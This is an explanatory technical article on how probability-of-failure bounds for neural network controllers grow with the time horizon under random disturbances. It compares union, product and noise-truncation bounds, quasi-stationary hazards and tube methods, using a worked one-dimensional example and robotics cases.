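# How failure-probability bounds grow with the time horizon when neural controllers are verified under random disturbances

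## What does a safety bound over T steps claim?

A neural network controller is a trained network that chooses a machine's actions, such as the motor commands of a drone or the push on a cart that balances a pole. Verifying such a controller means proving mathematically that the machine stays out of dangerous states. Wind gusts, sensor errors and gaps in the physical model disturb a real machine at random, and if those disturbances can be large, no proof can rule out danger. A verifier for noisy systems therefore proves only an upper bound on the probability that the system becomes unsafe within a fixed number of control steps, called the horizon and written T. The bound grows with T, often until it carries no information. Some of that growth comes from the system and some from the method of proof.

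Most work on the problem uses a model that runs in discrete time. At each step the controller reads the state x, a list of numbers such as positions and speeds, and outputs an action u. The next state is

x' = f(x, u) + v,

where f describes the physics and v is random noise, fresh at every step and independent of all earlier noise. Since u depends only on x, controller and physics together form a closed loop: one map from the present state to the next, plus noise. Mazouz, Muvvala and colleagues (2022), in *Safety Guarantees for Neural Network Dynamic Systems via Stochastic Barrier Functions*, study this form with normally distributed noise, and let a single network stand for the controller and a learned model of the physics joined together. Two sets complete the problem. The safe set contains the states that the system may visit, and the initial set contains the states in which it may start.

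A system with one state variable will serve as the running example. Its physics is x' = x + u + v, and its controller has two neurons:

u = −0.5 ReLU(x) + 0.5 ReLU(−x),

where ReLU(z) is z for positive z and 0 otherwise. For positive x only the first neuron is active, and for negative x only the second, and in both cases u = −0.5x. The closed loop is therefore x' = 0.5x + v. The noise v is normal with mean 0 and standard deviation 0.25, the safe set is |x| ≤ 1, and the system starts at 0.

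Each step halves the state, which divides its variance by four, and then adds the noise variance of 0.0625. Starting from zero, the standard deviation of x is 0.25 after one step, 0.280 after two and 0.286 after three. It settles where the variance s² reproduces itself:

s² = 0.25s² + 0.0625, so s² = 0.0625 / 0.75 ≈ 0.0833 and s ≈ 0.289.

The edge of the safe set thus lies about 3.46 long-run standard deviations from the centre. This system is simple enough to analyse without a verifier. The exact distribution of x_k, the state after k steps, is available for every k, so each bound can be compared with the true value.

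### Unsafe at one step, or at some step

The failure probability over T steps is the probability that the state lies outside the safe set at least once:

P(x_k is unsafe for some k from 0 to T).

The safety probability is one minus the failure probability. If the initial set holds more than one state, the usual convention is to use the worst one. *Safety Certification for Stochastic Systems via Neural Barrier Functions* (Mathiesen, Calvert and Laurenti, 2022) defines safety as the lowest probability, over all permitted starting states, of staying in the safe set up to the horizon. *Probabilistic Control Barrier Functions* (Mestres, Werner and colleagues, 2025) is stricter and requires the guarantee from every point of the safe set. It uses a finite horizon because unbounded noise eventually drives the state out of the safe set whatever the controller does.

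This quantity is different from the probability of being unsafe at one particular step. In the running example, the single-step probability levels off at about 0.00053, or 1 in 1,900, and is never higher at any earlier step. The chance of being unsafe is therefore below 0.06% at every step, however long the system runs, but this figure is not the probability that a run of 10,000 steps will be unsafe at some point.

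Single-step probabilities don't determine the probability that a run is unsafe at some point in T steps, because they leave out the dependence between steps. Suppose that a system has a 1% chance of being unsafe at each of 100 steps. If the same 1% of runs are unsafe at every step, the failure probability is 1%. If a different 1% of runs are unsafe at each step, every run fails. If the steps are independent, the failure probability is about 63%.

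In robot motion planning, the two requirements are called pointwise and joint chance constraints. *Risk-Averse Trajectory Optimization via Sample Average Approximation* (2023) notes that pointwise constraints do not bound the probability of a violation over the whole planning horizon, and *CC-VPSTO* (2024) adopts joint constraints for online planning because the effect of uncertainty accumulates over time. The distinction also matters when reading verification papers. Liu, Jafarpour and Chen (2025), in *Safety Verification of Nonlinear Stochastic Systems via Probabilistic Tube*, point out that a line of earlier methods, including their own, approximates the reachable states at only one time and so certifies safety only at that time. Extending the certificate to a whole trajectory takes a further argument, which weakens the guarantee.

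### Steps and seconds

T is the number of decisions the controller makes. The time covered is T multiplied by the control period. With a control period of 0.01 s, 10 steps cover 0.1 s and an hour takes 360,000 steps.

Real controllers can run even faster. *MonoRace* (Bahnam, Ferede and colleagues, 2026) describes the drone that beat three human world champions in a 2025 race in Abu Dhabi. Its controller is a small network, with three layers of 64 neurons, that sends motor commands 500 times a second. The fastest run took 16.56 s, or about 8,280 control steps. A ten-step guarantee would cover 0.02 s, in which the drone travels a little over half a metre at its top speed of 100 km/h.

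Horizons from different papers are therefore hard to compare unless the period is known. A designer gains little by choosing longer steps. They reduce T for the same flight, but more disturbance accumulates within each step, and a discrete-time model misses any excursion that begins and ends between two steps. The running example does not specify a period, but at 0.01 s per step, T = 1,000 would be ten seconds.

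### Sound, vacuous and estimated

A number p is a sound upper bound if a proof shows that the failure probability is at most p from every state in the initial set. Many papers give the equivalent lower bound on the safety probability, 1 − p. A sound bound can be far above the true failure probability. If the true value is 0.001, then 0.002 and 0.4 are both sound bounds, but 0.4 is of little use to anyone who needs a safety probability above 99.9%, the sort of level that Liu and colleagues mention.

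A bound of 1 is vacuous, since every probability is at most 1. Several methods compute the bound as a sum, which can be well above 1, and authors then usually report a certified safety probability of zero. Mazouz and colleagues got this result for a five-dimensional model of the Husky, a wheeled robot that had to stay in its lane. The certified safety probability was 0.00 for every division of the state space they tested. This means that the proof did not rule out the robot leaving its lane. It does not show that the robot is likely to leave, and a perfectly safe robot could have received the same result.

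Soundness also holds only for the model. When Bahnam and colleagues compared their simulator with real flights, it predicted lap times well but crashes less well, because it did not accurately model the vision system's errors. A correct proof about the simulator's equations would leave the same gap between model and reality. Finite-precision arithmetic adds a smaller gap. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) note in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* that many verification algorithms implicitly assume exact real numbers, while the networks run in finite precision.

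The obvious alternative to a proof is Monte Carlo simulation, which runs the closed loop many times with random noise and counts the failures. The fraction of runs that fail approaches the true failure probability as the number of runs grows, but with finitely many runs it may be too high or too low. *Worst-Case Probability Bounds for Finite-Horizon Safety under Moment Uncertainty* (2026) therefore classes this estimate as neither a certified upper bound nor a certified lower bound.

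Statistics can turn the count into a different kind of upper bound. If none of M independent runs fails, the 95% confidence upper bound e on the failure probability solves (1 − e)^M = 0.05, so e is roughly 3/M. A thousand runs without a failure give a bound of about 0.003, and a bound of one in a million requires about three million such runs. In *Importance Sampling for Statistical Certification of Viable Initial Sets*, Dietrich, Krasowski and colleagues (2026) describe "two layers of probability" in such guarantees: the failure probability itself and the chance that the sample was misleading. To reduce the number of runs needed, they sample more often where failures are likely and reweight the results. In a braking test for adaptive cruise control, the error of their bound shrank roughly as 1/N with N samples, compared with 1/√N for ordinary sampling. The sample could still be misleading,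 however, and the result applies to starting states drawn from a chosen distribution, whereas a sound bound in the sense above covers the worst starting state.

An advantage of simulation for long horizons is that the width of its statistical margin depends on the number of runs and the number of failures, not directly on T, although longer runs take more computing time. When the failure probability in question is a few per cent and the starting state is known, simulation will often be more informative than a proof. Proofs are more useful when the tolerable probability is tiny or the guarantee has to hold from every starting state.

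### What the verifier knows about the network

A region contains infinitely many states, so a proof about all of them cannot rely on evaluating the network at each one. Bound propagation instead passes the region through the network layer by layer and computes guaranteed lower and upper limits on the outputs. In the simplest version, the limits are constants, which give an interval for each output. A tighter version uses linear functions of the input, one below the network's output and one above it.

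The two-neuron controller shows how the versions differ. For x in [−1, 1], interval bounds put each ReLU between 0 and 1, so u lies between −0.5 and 0.5 and x + u between −1.5 and 1.5. The true range of x + u is −0.5 to 0.5. The interval bounds are too wide because they ignore how u depends on x. The controller always pushes against the state, but the bounds also cover cases where it pushes the other way. Linear bounds keep much of this dependence, and one valid choice of lines confines x + u to within 0.25 of its true value, 0.5x. If the verifier also splits the region at x = 0, each neuron is linear on each half, and the linear bounds become exact.

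Branch and bound splits a region into smaller ones when the bounds on it are too loose. The tool α,β-CROWN, which won the 2026 competition that Ladner and colleagues report on, combines this method with linear bound propagation. Each query in that competition pairs a condition on a network's inputs with one on its outputs and contains no probabilities, so a verifier for noisy systems has to add the probabilistic part.

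Mazouz and colleagues' results for a pendulum show how much the quality of these bounds matters. For a network with one hidden layer of 64 neurons and a state space divided into 120 regions, interval bounds gave a certified safety probability of 0.468, and linear bounds gave 0.995. With 480 regions, the interval figure rose to 0.854. The pendulum, its network and its noise were the same throughout. By the paper's own formula, the 0.468 can only refer to a horizon of one step, so the bound on the failure probability is already 0.532 at T = 1.

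### Two sources of growth

A bound on the failure probability can rise with T for two reasons. The first is that the system's true risk accumulates. Noise can push the state out of the safe set at each further step, and a run that has failed once stays counted as failed, so the true failure probability can never fall as T increases. A sound bound cannot be lower than this probability. Only a change to the system, such as a better controller, weaker noise or a larger safe set, can reduce the true risk.

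The second part is slack added by the proof, and it may grow at quite a different rate. Liu and colleagues observe that adding up single-step probabilities can be conservative, especially over long horizons. *LUCID* (2025), a work on certifying stochastic systems with learned models, reports that the guarantees barrier certificates give over T steps can also be overly conservative in practice. These certificates bound the risk through a function of the state whose expected value can rise only slowly. A better proof can remove this slack without changing the machine. A published bound is the sum of the two parts, and in most applications nobody knows the true failure probability, so nobody can tell from the bound alone how large each part is. In the running example, we can compute both.

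## How fast does the true failure probability grow?

In the running example, the risk of leaving the safe set at the next step depends on the current state. From the edge of the set, x = 1, the next state is 0.5 plus noise, and it lands outside with probability 2.3%. From the centre, x = 0, the noise has to exceed four standard deviations in either direction, which happens with probability 0.000063, or about 1 in 16,000. No safe state has a lower risk, so 0.000063 is a lower bound on the failure probability at every horizon.

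### A floor that no method can beat

Let p be the smallest chance, over all safe states, of leaving the safe set at the next step, and let S_k be the probability that a run stays safe at every step up to k. A run that is safe up to step k + 1 must first be safe up to step k and then not leave. Wherever it is after k steps, it leaves next with probability at least p, because the new noise is independent of everything that came before. Therefore

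S_{k+1} ≤ (1 − p) S_k.

S_0 is at most 1, so applying the inequality T times gives

S_T ≤ (1 − p)^T.

If p is positive, the right-hand side tends to 0 and the failure probability tends to 1. With p = 0.000063, the probability of failure is at least 6.1% within 1,000 steps and at least 47% within 10,000 steps. So no method can certify 99% safety for this system beyond 158 steps.

A better controller would not lower this floor. Whatever the network outputs, the next state is some number m plus the noise v, and m = 0 gives the best chance of staying between −1 and 1. The controller u = −x achieves m = 0 from every state, so the closed loop becomes x' = v and the failure probability equals the floor. The controller in the example corrects only half of each deviation, so its true failure probability is above the floor. Only weaker noise or a wider safe set would lower the floor itself.

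Some systems have safe states from which they cannot become unsafe in one step, so p is zero. The argument still works for blocks of M steps. If the chance of leaving the safe set within M steps is at least q from every safe state, the
probability of staying safe for T steps is at most (1 − q)^(T/M) whenever T is a multiple of M. Jung (2012), in *Exit times for multivariate autoregressive processes*, uses the same idea to show that the mean first exit time is at most 2M/q.

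### Is failure certain in the long run?

Mathiesen and colleagues justify their restriction to finite horizons by remarking that if the noise has unbounded support, meaning that arbitrarily large values are possible, the probability of entering any unsafe region over an unbounded horizon is "trivially 1". This is correct for leaving the safe set in their own model, and it follows from the floor. Their noise is added to the state and has the same distribution at every step, and their safe set is bounded. So wherever the controller aims the next state, the noise pushes it outside the safe set with probability at least some fixed p > 0.

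Unbounded noise alone is not sufficient, though. Suppose a vehicle moves away from a wall according to x' = x + 0.1 + v, with the same normal noise as before, and only x < 0 is unsafe. The safe set is now unbounded, and the one-step risk falls towards zero as the vehicle gets further away, so no uniform p exists. By a standard bound for random walks, a vehicle starting from x = 1 has at most a 4.1% chance of ever hitting the wall.

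The remark can also fail on a bounded safe set if the effect of the noise fades as the state approaches zero. An example is x' = (0.5 + v)x with the same safe set, |x| ≤ 1. Each noise value v can be as large as in the running example, but here it multiplies the state. The expected square of the state shrinks to 0.3125 of its value at each step. From x = 0.1, these expected squares add up to less than 0.005 over all future steps, so the chance of ever leaving the safe set is below 0.5%.

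Leaving the safe set is also different from entering an unsafe region. Mathiesen and colleagues confine the analysis to a bounded region X, stop the process when it leaves X, and define the unsafe region as the part of X outside the safe set. When they construct their neural certificates, they set the certificate's value to zero outside X, which treats an exit from X as harmless. If X in the running example is the interval from −1 to 2, the unsafe region is the interval from 1 to 2. Every run eventually leaves the safe set, but by symmetry half of the runs leave to the left, where they stop outside X without entering the unsafe region. The probability of entering the unsafe region over an unbounded horizon is therefore about one half. Whether the remark holds here depends on whether the guarantee covers leaving the safe set or entering the unsafe region.

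*Bounding Stochastic Safety* (2024) more carefully says that unbounded disturbances *can* make infinite-horizon guarantees impossible, and attributes this to a constant risk of failure at every step. Bounding the noise doesn't always remove the problem. *PAC Infinite-Time Safety Guarantees for Stochastic Systems with Unknown Probabilistic Distributions* (Wu, Ong and Xue, 2026) considers continuous dynamics, a closed and bounded safe set, and noise that fills a closed and bounded set. It proves that some starting state has a positive chance of remaining safe forever if and only if the safe set contains an invariant set, one that the system cannot leave whatever the noise does. If we cut off the noise in the running example at ±0.5, the interval from −1 to 1 is invariant. With a cut-off at ±0.6, several large pushes in a row can carry the state from 0 to 0.6, then 0.9, then 1.05. The safe set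 then contains no invariant set, so every run eventually fails.

### Why the hazard settles down

The floor uses the safest state at every step, but a real run is rarely in exactly that state. The true failure probability depends on the hazard, the probability of failing at the next step given that the run has been safe so far. In the running example, a numerical calculation gives a hazard of 0.006% at the first step, 0.034% at the second, 0.047% at the third and 0.050% at the fourth. After that it stays at about 0.051%.

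The early steps are safer because the state starts at the centre and needs time to spread out. If the state starts at the edge, the early steps are riskier, with a hazard of 2.3% at the first step and about 0.3% at the second. The closed loop halves the influence of the starting state at each step, so the hazards from both starts soon approach the same value.

That common value comes from the quasi-stationary distribution. This is a distribution of the state that reproduces itself among surviving runs: if the state has this distribution now, and the runs that fail at the next step are discarded, the remaining runs have the same distribution again. Every step therefore removes the same fraction h of the survivors. After T steps the fraction left is

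(1 − h)^T = exp(−λT), where λ = −ln(1 − h).

For small h, λ and h are almost equal. *On the Hill relation and the mean reaction time for metastable processes*, a 2020 paper on rare transitions, includes the result as a lemma. If the process starts from a quasi-stationary distribution, its exit time has a geometric distribution, as does the number of coin tosses until the first head.

Champagnat and Villemonais (2017), in *General criteria for the study of quasi-stationarity*, prove that such a distribution exists and that runs approach it from other starting points, for systems of the form x' = f(x) + v with normal noise that stop on leaving a given set. Their theorem requires f to pull far-away states inwards by an ever larger amount, as f(x) = 0.5x does. The distance to the quasi-stationary distribution then shrinks at least geometrically (by a fixed factor per step). *Quasi-stationary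 distributions and population processes* (2011) links this convergence to the "mortality plateau" in biology, the observation that death rates stop rising at advanced ages.

For the running example, λ is about 0.00051, which is eight times the floor's p. It is slightly below 0.00053, the long-run chance that the state is unsafe at a given step, because some unsafe steps occur in runs that have already failed. The following table compares the floor, the true failure probability from x = 0, and the straight line λT.

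| T | Floor | True failure probability | λT |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.06% | 0.44% | 0.51% |
| 100 | 0.63% | 4.9% | 5.1% |
| 1,000 | 6.1% | 40% | 51% |
| 10,000 | 47% | 99.4% | 512% |

The mean time to failure is the expected number of steps until the first unsafe state. With a constant hazard h, it equals 1/h, which is about 1,950 steps here, or 19.5 seconds at 0.01 s per step. The mean is a poor guide to how long a machine can safely run, because about 63% of runs fail before it, half fail within 1,350 steps, and 5% fail within the first 100.

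### Walking machines that eventually fall

Robots that walk on uneven ground show the same behaviour on a much longer time scale. Byl and Tedrake (2009), in *Metastable Walking Machines*, call such systems metastable because they can keep going for a very long time but are certain to fail eventually. Their simplest model is a rimless wheel, which has eight spokes around a central mass. It rolls down a slope and loses energy each time a spoke hits the ground. At every step they draw the slope from a nearly normal distribution with mean 8° and standard deviation 1.5°. The wheel fails when it is too slow to complete another step.

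Byl and Tedrake divide the wheel's speed into 250 values, add one state for failure, and compute the matrix of transition probabilities. Its largest eigenvalue is 1 and corresponds to the failed state, which no run leaves. The second is 0.999998446, the fraction of surviving runs that also survive the next step, so the hazard is about 1.55 in a million per step and the mean time to failure is about 643,600 steps. The third is roughly 0.5, so the influence of the initial speed falls by about half with each step, and the mean time to failure is nearly the same for every initial speed in the model.

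A single hazard describes failure well because the gap between the second and third eigenvalues is large. Start-up takes a few steps, while failure typically takes hundreds of thousands. The wheel's failure probability is about 0.16% over 1,000 steps and about 1.5% over 10,000, so it grows almost exactly in proportion to the horizon T.

The second model, the compass gait, has two rigid legs joined at a hip. With a slope deviation of 0.5°, it walks for 180,000 steps on average. At 1.0°, the mean drops to 390 steps according to one figure caption and to about 20 according to another, so doubling the noise shortens the mean time by a factor of at least 460. The mean time also depends on the information available to the controller. A version with a motor at the hip was tested on ground whose height changes by a standard deviation of 1 cm per step. Its mean time was about 76 steps when the controller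 had only the statistics of the terrain, and 12,000 steps when it also had the height of the next step.

These figures are numerical estimates rather than sound bounds, because interpolating between grid points adds a little noise. The approach also works for neural controllers. *Mesh-based Tools to Analyze Deep Reinforcement Learning Policies for Underactuated Biped Locomotion* (2019) uses it to compute mean times to failure for walking policies trained by deep reinforcement learning.

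The hazard is usually nearly constant, but not always. When Byl and Tedrake had a controlled walker cross the same seven metres of terrain repeatedly, several eigenvalues lay just inside the unit circle. The state distribution kept cycling as the walker passed the same obstacles, so a single quasi-stationary hazard did not describe every step. Slow changes such as wear or a draining battery would also make the hazard drift unless the model includes them in the state.

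### Why small changes in noise matter so much

The sensitivity of the walkers follows a general law. In the theory that the mathematicians Mark Freidlin and Alexander Wentzell developed for continuous-time systems, weak noise of size σ disturbs a system that otherwise returns to a stable point. As *Freidlin-Wentzell collision-laws between self-stabilizing diffusions* (2026) restates the result, the time until the system leaves a region around that point grows exponentially as the noise weakens. To leading order,

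mean exit time ≈ exp(c/σ²),

where c is the exit cost, a measure of the smallest total push that carries the state from the stable point to the boundary. The approximation gives the exponent correctly but leaves out factors that vary more slowly with σ.

A discrete-time counterpart of this law applies to the running example. In *Exit times for some nonlinear autoregressive processes*, Högnäs and Jung (2025) study exits from the interval between −1 and 1 for x' = f(x) + v, where v is normal noise. When f(x) = ax with a between −1 and 1, the exit cost is (1 − a²)/2, a result they take from earlier work. For a = 0.5, this is 0.375.

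The cost is half the sum of the squared noise values along the path out that minimises this sum. A single push from 0 to 1 takes a noise value of 1, or four standard deviations, and has a cost of 0.5. Moving out gradually, through 0.125, 0.25 and 0.5 to 1, has a lower cost because the closed loop removes only half of the current distance from 0 at each step. The last push along this path is 0.75, or three standard deviations, and the earlier ones are smaller. The actual hazard is so much higher than the floor because runs that fail tend to do so from around 0.5, where the one-step risk is 0.13%, after earlier noise has moved them outwards.

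At σ = 0.25 the exponent is 0.375/0.0625 = 6, so the formula gives exp(6), or about 400 steps. The true mean time is 1,950 steps, nearly five times as long. The formula is useful for predicting how the mean time changes with the noise. Halving σ to 0.125 raises the exponent from 6 to 24, and the true mean time rises to about 230 billion steps. At 0.01 s per step, the mean time increases from about 20 seconds to more than 70 years. Doubling the width of the safe set would have the same effect.

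Jung extends the result to linear systems with several state variables. The exponent is then d²/2, where d is the distance from the centre to the boundary, measured in long-run standard deviations of the state in that direction. In the running example, d is 3.46, which again gives an exponent of 6.

If the physics is linear, a controller built from ReLU neurons makes the closed loop piecewise linear. Högnäs and Jung derive upper bounds on the exponent for several piecewise linear maps. One such map is linear near the centre and constant further out. With a slope of 0.5, their bound stays at 0.375 if the constant part starts at 0.5 or beyond. The most likely path jumps directly from 0.5 to 1, so a stronger correction between those points does not block it.

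The law has limits. *Freidlin-Wentzell type exit-time estimates for time-inhomogeneous diffusions and their applications* (Aleksian and Villeneuve, 2025) extends the exponential growth to dynamics that change over time, provided they stay uniformly close to time-independent dynamics. The noise distribution matters more. With heavy-tailed noise, in which very large shocks are far more common than under a normal distribution, one big shock is enough to cause a failure. Mean exit times then grow only as a power of the inverse noise level, according to work that *Asymptotic first exit times of the Chafee-Infante equation* generalises. A hazard of one in a billion computed under normal noise may therefore be badly wrong for a machine whose real disturbances include occasional large impacts.

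### When linear growth is correct

Once the start-up phase is over, the failure probability is close to

1 − exp(−λT) = λT − (λT)²/2 + ...

While λT is small, the first term dominates, and doubling the horizon nearly doubles the risk. In this range, a bound that grows in proportion to T reflects how the true risk grows. For a system with a positive hazard, a constant bound would eventually fall below the true failure probability and become unsound.

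Even at longer horizons, the straight line λT is a fairly tight bound. It becomes vacuous when λT reaches 1, where the true failure probability is 63%. Until then, it is at most 1.58 times the true value, apart from the start-up effect. Overstating λ can loosen the bound much more. If a method proved a bound of 0.01T for the running example, the bound would become vacuous at T = 100, where the true failure probability is 4.9%. With the correct slope, it would last about 20 times as long.

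The small-noise law also shows how easily this mistake can happen. A fixed error in the proof inflates the apparent risk more when the system is safer. Suppose loose bounds on the network force a verifier to treat the safe set as |x| ≤ 0.9 instead of |x| ≤ 1. At σ = 0.25, the smaller set has a hazard of about 0.0017, more than three times the true one. At σ = 0.125, the same error multiplies the hazard by about 100.

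## Why do union bounds over steps grow linearly, and how much does that cost?

The simplest bound on the failure probability comes from looking at each step separately and adding up the risks. Since the starting state is safe, a run fails when the state is unsafe at one or more of the steps 1 to T. The union bound, also called Boole's inequality, then gives

failure probability ≤ q_1 + q_2 + ... + q_T,

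where q_k is the probability that the state is unsafe at step k. To see why, count the unsafe steps in a run. The count is zero if the run stays safe and at least one if it fails, so its average over all runs is at least the failure probability. That average is the sum on the right. The argument holds however the steps depend on each other, and a verifier needs only the distribution of the state at one step at a time.

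The union bound grows linearly because the per-step term q_k levels off. In the running example it settles at 0.00053, so the bound is about 0.00053T and becomes vacuous near T = 1,880. At T = 1,000 the bound is 53% and the true failure probability is 40%, while no controller could get below 6.1%. For a designer who needs 99% safety, the bound certifies 20 steps. The true failure probability passes 1% at almost the same horizon, so nearly all of the bound's growth up to that point reflects a real increase in the system's risk of failure.

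### One excursion, several counts

The union bound is looser for other systems because their failing runs spend more steps unsafe on average. If runs continue after their first failure, the sum of the q_k equals the failure probability multiplied by the average number of unsafe steps in a failing run. In the running example, this average is about 1.04 at short horizons, because the closed loop halves the state at each step and the state is rarely unsafe for two steps in a row. At T = 1,000 it is 1.3, mostly because some runs fail, recover and fail again.

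A slower loop, x' = 0.99x + v, with the standard deviation of the noise reduced to 0.041, has the same long-run spread as before, so each step again contributes 0.00053 to the bound once the state has reached that spread. But a state that has drifted past 1 tends to stay there for a while, so the union bound counts the same excursion about ten times. The bound becomes vacuous near T = 2,000, where the true failure probability is still below 10%.

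A faster control rate has the same effect. If the controller runs ten times as often on the same physical motion, the sum has ten times as many terms of about the same size, while the true risk barely changes. *On The Evaluation of Collision Probability along a Path* (2023) reports that, for robot paths, the gap between the summed bound and the true probability grows when the path has too many checkpoints. *Monte Carlo Motion Planning for Robot Trajectory Optimization Under Uncertainty* (Janson, Schmerling and Pavone, 2015) finds that the usual ways of combining checkpoint risks can be wrong by large factors even in simple examples, and estimates the risk by simulation instead.

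One remedy is to count entries into the unsafe set rather than time spent there. Every failing run has a first step at which it goes from safe to unsafe, so adding up the probabilities of these crossings also gives a sound bound. *Collision Probabilities for Continuous-Time Systems Without Sampling* (2020) uses this idea to build a continuous-time approximation, and its estimate converges to the true failure probability as the time intervals shrink. However, the calculation needs the joint distribution of the state before and after each crossing.

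### Multiplying instead of adding

If the chance of leaving the safe set at the next step is at most ε from every safe state, then a run survives T steps with probability at least (1 − ε)^T. The argument is the same as for the floor, but with the riskiest safe state in place of the safest and the inequality reversed. Mestres and colleagues prove this bound for controllers that satisfy a one-step condition at every safe state.

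The resulting product bound on the failure probability, 1 − (1 − ε)^T, is close to the sum εT while εT is small, just as the true failure probability is close to λT at short horizons. With ε = 0.0001, the sum is 1% and the product bound is 0.995% at T = 100. They are 10% and 9.5% at T = 1,000, and 100% and 63% at T = 10,000. The product bound always stays below 100%, but both bounds are too large to be of much use by the time they differ substantially.

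The value of ε matters far more. In the running example, the riskiest safe state is the edge, where ε is 2.3%. The product bound is therefore 21% after 10 steps and 90% after 100, when the true failure probability from the centre is 4.9%. The union bound is much tighter because q_k reflects where the state is likely to be, and the state is seldom near the edge. However, the product bound covers every starting state in the safe set.

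This problem arises in Mestres and colleagues' simulation of a four-legged robot walking down a narrow corridor. They allow a risk of 0.1 per step over 20 steps of 0.1 s, which guarantees a safety probability of only 0.9^20, or 12%. In 400 simulated runs per method, far fewer robots left the corridor than the permitted 88%. Mestres and colleagues attribute the gap partly to limited knowledge of the noise and partly to a condition that is applied to one state at a time, without accounting for the rest of the trajectory. A 99% guarantee over the same two seconds would need a per-step risk of about 0.0005.

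The guarantee must also hold at *every* safe state. In *PAC One-Step Safety Certification for Black-Box Discrete-Time Stochastic Systems*, Wu, Wagner and colleagues (2025) use samples to certify that at least a chosen fraction of the safe states, measured by volume, have a low one-step risk. They propose applying the certificate again at each step, and acknowledge that it does not guarantee safety for every trajectory. Raising the certified one-step safety probability to the power T would not give a valid T-step bound, because the closed loop might steer most runs into the small uncertified fraction.

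Some motion planners multiply the single-step values 1 − q_k as if the steps were independent, which can make the estimated failure probability too low. In the earlier case where a different 1% of runs is unsafe at each of 100 steps, the estimate is 63%, but every run fails. This error cannot occur in the running example, because its states are normal with mean zero and its safe set is symmetric. Šidák's inequality guarantees that the estimate is not too low in such cases.

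### Cutting off the noise

Another approach replaces the random noise with a bounded disturbance, proves safety in the worst case, and adds the probability that the noise exceeds its bound. In the running example, the safe set is invariant when the noise is cut off at ±0.5, so a run can fail only if some noise value falls outside that range.

The cut-off is two standard deviations, and the noise exceeds it in magnitude with probability 4.55% at each step. Adding these probabilities over the steps gives a failure bound that reaches 1 at about T = 22, where the true failure probability is about 1.1%. Because the noise values are independent, the per-step probabilities of staying within the cut-off can be multiplied instead, but the resulting failure bound is still 64%. Both bounds count every noise value beyond the cut-off as a failure, although most of these values occur when the state is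 near the centre and do no harm. A wider cut-off would exclude fewer noise values, but the safe set would then contain no invariant set.

The table compares the bounds for the running example, started at 0.

| T | True failure probability | Union bound over states | Product from the riskiest state | Discarded noise, added up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.44% | 0.46% | 21% | 46% |
| 100 | 4.9% | 5.2% | 90% | 455% |
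| 1,000 | 40% | 53% | over 99.9% | 4,550% |

### How wide must the safe set be?

If the designer instead fixes the total risk, the safe set only has to widen slowly as the horizon grows. Suppose the total is δ = 1% and each step gets an equal share, δ/T. Let R be the smallest value for which the state leaves |x| ≤ R with probability at most δ/T at each step. For T = 100 the share is 0.0001, which corresponds to 3.89 standard deviations, so R is 1.12. For T = 10,000, R is 1.41, so a horizon 100 times as long needs a safe set only 26% wider.

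The reason is the shape of the normal distribution. Its tail beyond R shrinks roughly like exp(−R²/2s²), where s is the standard deviation of the state. Setting this equal to δ/T and solving for R gives

R ≈ s √(2 log(T/δ)),

so the margin grows as the square root of a logarithm. Overcounting is cheap on this scale too. A union bound that overstates the risk tenfold, as for the slow loop, costs about 11% in extra width at T = 10,000.

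The result depends on what is assumed about the tails of the noise. The next table gives R for a total risk of 1% under four kinds of reasoning. "Sub-Gaussian" noise has tails no heavier than those of a normal distribution with a given variance parameter. Any zero-mean noise with bounded support is sub-Gaussian. The last column uses only the variance, through Chebyshev's inequality.

| T | Exact normal tail | Sub-Gaussian bound | Noise cut off | Variance only |
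|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1.12 | 1.28 | 1.95 | 28.9 |
| 10,000 | 1.41 | 1.56 | 2.45 | 289 |
| 1,000,000 | 1.65 | 1.78 | 2.87 | 2,887 |

If only the variance of the noise is known, the margin grows as √(T/δ) and soon becomes too large to be useful. Sub-exponential noise, whose tails shrink like exp(−R) rather than exp(−R²), gives an intermediate margin proportional to log(T/δ). This case matters when randomness multiplies the state as well as adding to it. *Concentration-Based Probabilistic Reachability for Linear Systems under Multiplicative Uncertainty and Additive Noise* (Moussa, Ito and Ishii, 2026) derives margins of both types for such linear systems and shows that the probability level determines which is smaller.

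### Tubes around the noise-free path

*Safety Verification of Stochastic Systems* (Liu, Jafarpour and Chen, 2024) introduces set erosion, a verification method for nonlinear systems that is based on the logarithm. The method first computes a radius r such that, with probability at least 1 − δ, a noisy run stays within r of the noise-free run from the same starting state at all T steps. It then shrinks the safe set by r on every side. If an ordinary verifier can prove that the noise-free system stays inside the shrunken set, the noisy system is safe with probability at least 1 − δ.

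Their radius assumes sub-Gaussian noise of size σ and a Lipschitz constant L, meaning that one step of the closed loop multiplies the distance between any two states by at most L. For n state variables it is

r = σ √((L^(2T) − 1)/(L² − 1)) · √(ε₁n + ε₂ log(T/δ)),

with two constants ε₁ and ε₂. The second root contains the price of the union bound. The first describes how noise accumulates, and it builds on a single-step result that *Probabilistic Reachability of Discrete-Time Nonlinear Stochastic Systems* (2024) shows to be exact for linear systems.

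The first root is very sensitive to L. At T = 1,000 it is about 7 for L = 0.99, 32 for L = 1 and 148,000 for L = 1.01. Margins therefore grow slowly only when the system is contracting (L below 1), and the verifier has to prove the contraction, which can be the hard part for neural controllers. In the running example the true L is 0.5, but the common shortcut of multiplying the norms of the network's layers bounds the controller's Lipschitz constant only by 1, and hence that of x + u by 2. With L = 2 the first root is already 591 at T = 10.

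Liu, Jafarpour and Chen test the method on x' = 0.99x + v with a noise variance of 0.001, over 100 and 200 steps. For larger safe sets, their bound on the failure probability is close to the failure rate in three million simulated runs, and far below an earlier barrier-based bound. They also compare the method with cutting off the noise and using a worst-case bound. For L = 0.99, the worst-case radius is up to 14 times as large, because it allows for disturbances that all push the same way, whereas random disturbances partly cancel.

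Their second test is a unicycle model that steers around three obstacles for 500 steps of 0.01 s, or five seconds, with δ = 0.0001. All 20,000 simulated runs avoided the obstacles. This is consistent with the guarantee but doesn't confirm it, because the 95% confidence upper bound on the failure probability after 20,000 runs without a collision is about 0.00015, which is still above δ. They also estimated the Lipschitz constants with a simulation-driven method, so the guarantee depends on the accuracy of those estimates.

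A plain union bound is useless in continuous time because there are infinitely many instants. In their later work on probabilistic tubes, Liu and colleagues instead use a martingale argument, which bounds the largest deviation over the whole run at once. If the closed loop neither contracts nor expands, the radius for the whole run equals the radius for the final instant alone, with no log T term. But for contracting systems, the argument gives a tube that is far too wide at early times. They therefore split the run into short blocks, apply the martingale argument within each block, and take a union bound across blocks. With a contraction rate of 0.5 per unit of time and a horizon of 10, this reduces the dominant factor from 148 to about 3.3.

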